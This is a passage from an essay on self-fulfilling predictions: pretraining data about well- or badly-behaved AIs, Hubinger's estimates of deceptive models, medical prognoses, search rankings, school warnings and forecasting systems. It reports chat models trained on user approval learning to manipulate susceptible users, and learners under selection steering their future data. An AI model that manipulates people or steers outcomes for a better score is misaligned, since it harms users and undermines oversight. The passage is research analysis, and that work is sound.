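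Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same further training on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pre-trained on ordinary data chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pre-trained with added documents about well-behaved AIs. So pre-training data still affects a model's behaviour after developers have turned it into an assistant. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of the training before this stage gave most of the benefit, and the method lowered average scores on ordinary ability tests by at most 4 percentage points.

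But the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs also ended up choosing harmful actions less often than the one trained on ordinary data, the opposite of what self-fulfilling misalignment would produce. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training. They also found that adding such documents in some other ways did cause lasting harm.

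These numbers allow a rough check on the conditioning hypothesis. Further training took the ordinary model from 45% to 34%, which multiplies the odds of a harmful choice by about 0.63. If the training had been equally strong evidence for every model, it would have taken the model with good examples from 9% to about 6%, and the one with bad examples from 51% to about 40%. Instead, the model with good examples stayed at 9%, and the one with bad examples fell below 34%. This suggests that further training did more than apply one fixed update to whatever the models had learned before. It doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the prompts differed between the two stages and the evidence needn't affect every model equally.

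The questions also cover only a single turn, in which each model chose between two written options. Its choices show how it expects an AI assistant to behave, which is a suitable test for a theory about prediction, but they don't show how it would act during a long task. The further training in this study also didn't include reinforcement learning on long tasks, where the conditioning hypothesis is hardest to defend.

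### What became of the 2023 plan

Hubinger put the chance of deception at 5 to 10% for models with little or no training after pre-training and at about 30% for language models in general, which implies that most of the risk comes from the later training. The higher figure included cases where the RLHF conditioning hypothesis fails because developers have added more training on top. It counted only models that were themselves deceptive, not honest predictors playing a deceptive character. The two forecasts address slightly different questions, but they suggest how much he thought depended on the hypothesis.

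He still pictures the model as playing characters, and training as a choice among the things it can portray. But he no longer assumes that the outcome of that choice is safe by default. In November 2025 he argued that reinforcement learning on a stronger model might favour a convincing but misaligned superintelligent character.

Careful conditioning has become less competitive since early 2023, when it looked like a small change to what companies were already doing. Leading developers now train their models to act, and a company that kept to conditioning would have to give up whatever that training adds. Hubinger and colleagues had also worried that a careless user could easily bypass careful conditions. With an agent, this can happen even when the user is careful, because most of what the model reads comes from web pages, program outputs and messages from other systems, which no one selects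 to keep the predicted author human.

The 2023 picture no longer works as a safety argument. The argument required a model that was only a predictor and was myopic about each output, but reinforcement learning on long tasks rewards a model for choosing its words by their later results. A model trained this way may still behave well, but the reason Hubinger and colleagues had for expecting that no longer applies.

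The view of language models as predictors has held up better as an account of where an assistant's behaviour comes from. In *Alignment Pretraining*, documents making up about 1% of the training data changed how often a model chose harmful actions, and much of the difference remained after the model was trained to be an assistant. We would expect this if later training partly selects from characters the model has already learned. It is still unclear how much of the difference would remain after heavy training on long tasks. Researchers could test this by giving the paper's four models the same long course of reinforcement learning as agents and checking whether the gap in their rates of harmful choices, between 9% and 34%, closes.

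## Do forecasts change outcomes, and do trained systems exploit it?

A predictor will steer outcomes only if its forecasts can change them and training or selection leads it to use that influence. Researchers have measured how forecasts and rankings affect people in hospitals, schools and web searches. Much less is known about what trained systems do with such influence, because most of the experiments are small simulations.

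### Prognoses that end treatment

Doctors often have to predict whether a patient in a coma will recover. If the prognosis is poor, they and the family may agree to withdraw life support, and the patient then dies, as predicted. According to *Burying our mistakes*, as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment, and these decisions closely track doctors' predictions of survival.

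Many of these patients would have died anyway. In *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter*, Mayli Mertens calls a prognosis "transformative" if it changes the outcome and "operative" if it leads to a death that would have happened regardless. Once treatment stops, it is very hard to tell which kind a prognosis was. Both kinds also keep doctors from learning, because a test that wrongly predicts a bad outcome never appears wrong.

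Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often the prognosis might have changed the outcome in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*. They reviewed 1,431 patients at one American centre who were in a coma after cardiac arrest and later died. Of these patients, 61% died after life support was withdrawn because of a poor neurological prognosis, and the rest died of organ failure or another arrest. Groups of three or four experts reviewed each case and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

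| Estimated chance of recovery | Cases where at least one expert thought so | Cases where all experts thought so |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 63.8% | 15.9% |
| At least 5% | 31.0% | 4.9% |
| At least 10% | 14.2% | 1.3% |

Experts often saw some chance of recovery but rarely agreed that it was substantial. Their estimates are opinions rather than observed outcomes, and the experts knew that the patients had died. The estimates may also be too low, because the experts had learned from records in which patients with bad signs die after doctors withdraw treatment.

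It is better to follow patients whose doctors kept treating them. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest and did not have life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of them had a good outcome. A single early sign could mislead. Of the patients who went on to do well, 29 had their pupil and corneal reflexes tested in the first week, and the reflexes were absent in 5. But no patient with two or more bad signs in the first two weeks had a good outcome.

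This suggests that withdrawal changes few outcomes when several tests agree, and that the danger is mainly in uncertain cases. But with only 33 good outcomes, the true error rate for two bad signs could still be as high as 9%.

### A model that stays accurate by doing harm

Hospitals also use statistical models to decide whom to treat, and usually judge these models by their accuracy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can harm patients. In its hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with a good forecast, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from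 the patients it would help.

Suppose the two groups are the same size and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours. With some invented survival rates, the result might look like this:

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survival, slow-growing tumours | Survival, fast-growing tumours | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (before the model) | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Patients with a good forecast | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

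The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises here because the harm fell on the group already expected to do worse.

van Amsterdam and colleagues proved a general version for a model that uses one yes-or-no feature in a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. If the treatment never hurts anyone and the hospital reserves it for patients with good forecasts, the AUC can't fall. That holds both when the hospital used to treat everyone, so that the model takes help away, and when it used to treat no one, so that the model adds help. If the hospital instead gives a helpful treatment to high-risk patients it previously left untreated, the AUC falls because the model has done good. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by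 more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

A calibration check, which compares forecast probabilities with actual rates, would catch the problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival and only 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after release can't have changed anything, and so was useless for decisions.

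But if the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the model will now correctly predict 20% for fast-growing tumours, and the hospital will go on denying those patients the treatment that would have doubled their chances. The forecast has become a fixed point, and neither measure of accuracy gives the hospital a reason to reconsider its policy.

### Rankings and clicks

Search engines allow a cleaner experiment, because a researcher can change the order of the results at random. A search engine ranks results by predicting what people want, though a ranking isn't quite a forecast. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how much the order itself affects what people click. They gave 85 volunteers a browser extension that sometimes swapped results or hid advertisements before the page appeared. Over five months it recorded about 57,000 clicks,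 nearly all on Google.

People clicked the top result 43% of the time when it stayed in place and 24% of the time when the extension moved it down one place. Moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. On pages with a shopping box, the box, the advertisements and a drop of one place together cut its clicks by 66%.

Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average, so if an engine ranks results by expected clicks, the data could confirm several different orders. But people didn't follow the order blindly, since Google's own first choice got more clicks in first place than the results that replaced it. The researchers had approached the volunteers personally, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone.

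Advertising shows a similar effect on a smaller base. *Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier observational study in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, a 21% increase over the second slot's average of 0.023.

### Warnings that schools may not act on

In a 1968 experiment, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers at an elementary school that a test had identified children who were about to make rapid progress. In fact, they had chosen about a fifth of the school's children at random. Eight months later, those children had gained more on an IQ test than their classmates. Because the selection was random, the false forecast was the only systematic difference between the groups. Later researchers disputed how large such effects are.

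A forecast about a pupil can come true through marking alone, just as the crime forecasts came true only in police records. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* gives the example of a teacher who expects a pupil to succeed and so marks the same work more generously. A predictor scored on those marks would look more accurate even though the pupil had learned nothing extra.

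Wisconsin's early-warning system is a much larger test, and its forecasts are meant to be self-defeating. Each year it estimates every middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, and schools are supposed to help the pupils it labels high-risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared pupils whose scores fell just above or below the cut-off for that label. These pupils are nearly identical except for the label, so a gap in their graduation rates would show the label's effect.

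The high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12, which is compatible with either no effect or quite a large one. The estimated effect of moving from low to moderate risk was about 2 points, and its interval also included zero. An earlier randomised trial of early-warning systems in 73 schools found slightly less chronic absence and no change in the other outcomes it measured.

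The Wisconsin forecasts did have predictive value. Nearly 97% of the pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, against fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may lack the guidance or money to turn a warning into effective help. If so, the forecasts had little influence because the people who read them had no way to change the result. In the coma wards, by contrast, the people who read the forecast control the patient's life support.

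### How selection can undo myopia

These cases show that predictions can change outcomes, sometimes a great deal, but none shows a model learning to exploit this. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested for that directly in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They built small tasks in which a learner could improve its future results by changing the data it would face.

In one of the tasks, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

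| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

In every round, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always defects averages −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues rewarded the learner only for the present round, so a properly myopic one should defect every time. Cooperation counts as a failure because it means the learner is giving up reward now to get more later.

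Ordinary learners almost always passed. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which developers use to tune learning settings. It trains many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and slightly changes every learner's settings. Many learners now failed by cooperating, although each one's training reward was as myopic as before. The outer loop compared learners by their latest rewards, so it favoured those whose earlier moves had raised those rewards. Failures were more common with large populations and frequent replacement.

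In a similar prediction task, the learner had to guess two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess for both was zero. But if it guessed more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became perfectly predictable in the next round. Ordinary training left the guesses near zero, while the outer loop often pushed that guess above 0.5. This worsened the learner's current score but made the next round easier, much as the oracle wrecks the bank early in the month to avoid losses on later forecasts.

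This supports Treutlein and Hudson's warning about developers who train twenty versions of a bank predictor and keep the one with the lowest live loss. It also shows that an outer loop can select for influence even if nobody designed it to.

Selection isn't necessary for this to happen. Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each move from experience, and they used no outer loop and gave future rewards no weight. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it tended to repeat its moves, it mostly cooperated after it had already cooperated, when rewards were higher. It then credited the present move with a benefit that came from the previous one. This resembles, in simpler form, the acausal influence that worried Hudson and Treutlein.

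### A remedy that worked only in the simplest tasks

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which several learners rotate through copies of the same task, changing places after every step. If one cooperates, the learner that takes its place gets the benefit, so cooperating no longer helps the first learner survive selection. In both tasks, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen in ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

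The remedy failed in a more realistic simulation, in which a small neural network recommended news articles and predicted which ones each reader would click. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article came back less often. The recommender could therefore raise its accuracy by learning its readers' interests, changing those interests, or driving away readers who were hard to predict.

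With the outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and the audience and its interests changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of reader. Some of this also happened without the outer loop, because Krueger and colleagues had built the effects into the simulation. The outer loop increased the shift only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Among less accurate ones, it was associated with less shift than ordinary training, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly good at the task before selection can favor this shortcut. Context swapping did not work well here.

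All these learners were tiny, and the researchers designed the tasks to reward influence. These experiments show that a myopic objective doesn't guarantee a myopic learner, but they don't show how often the problem would arise in practice. Hudson later got small networks to steer a simulated decision-maker, but only by letting the gradient flow through the decision.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chat models by reinforcement learning on the approval of simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users who were easy to influence, even when these were only about 2% of users, and behaved normally with the rest. The reward was for approval rather than accuracy, so the study didn't test forecasters. But its results make it harder to argue that a trained system wouldn't learn to identify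 which people it can influence.

### Forecasters built on language models

Developers now build forecasters from language models, often by letting a model search for news, reason about a question and give a probability. They commonly train these systems on questions that have already been resolved, mainly because waiting for new outcomes could take a year. As a side effect, training can't reward a model for influencing the outcomes, even under reinforcement learning, because they were settled before the model made its forecasts.

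Language models are now nearly as accurate as very good human forecasters. On ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, a group of elite human forecasters had a Brier loss of about 0.08 in October 2025, against about 0.10 for the best language model. The organisers expected the gap to close around the end of 2026.

As these systems improve, people have more reason to act on their forecasts. At present, a forecast entered in a tournament with hundreds of others probably has very little effect. A trader who bets on a forecast may move a market price, which other people then read as a forecast. A forecast would have far more influence if a government or central bank relied on it.

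### Where the loop opens

A feedback loop begins when developers retrain a model, or choose between versions of it, using outcomes that its published forecasts have influenced. This has already happened with some of the older systems in schools and hospitals.

Wisconsin trains new models every year on the five most recent groups of pupils with known results. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 used data on pupils who were in eighth grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16. Scores are available from 2013–14 on, so schools could have acted on them for three of the five groups. In Scotland, family doctors can see a score for each patient's risk of emergency admission and may act to reduce that risk. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* identifies these actions as a problem for the score's fourth version, because doctors were already using the third.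 A new model could rate a patient as low-risk because the old model's warning had kept that patient out of hospital.

That error could lead doctors to stop helping someone who needs help. It isn't steering, because ordinary retraining doesn't reward a model for causing outcomes. The danger changes when somebody compares models by their live accuracy.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* illustrates the difference with a model that gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. When the hospital retrains the model on such cases, its forecast for the next patient is even lower.

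Suppose that 12% of these patients would survive with the machine and 2% without it. The expected Brier losses are then:

| Forecast the hospital acts on | Actual survival | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12% | 0.106 |
| 9% | 2% | 0.025 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.020 |

Both 12% and 2% are correct once the hospital acts on them. Retraining takes the model from 9% to 2%, although no update rewards it for the deaths. But if the hospital tries two models and keeps the one with the lower loss, it will reject the model that correctly predicts 12% and keep the one that wrongly predicts 9%. The pessimistic model's loss is less than a quarter of the other's, because deaths are easier to predict when almost everyone dies. If the hospital repeats this selection for many groups of patients and many generations of models, its ordinary quality control becomes the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues describe.

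A company that sells a language-model forecaster could do the same by releasing several versions and keeping whichever had the best record on questions its customers act on. No published test seems to have checked whether any current AI forecaster steers in this way. Such a test would be fairly easy to run on a model with known reaction functions. A tester could ask for two forecasts about the original bank, first one that nobody will read and then one that depositors will see. The three rules that can't be distinguished using past data would all give 0.1 for the first forecast, but only a predictor that steers for a better Brier score would give 0 for the second.
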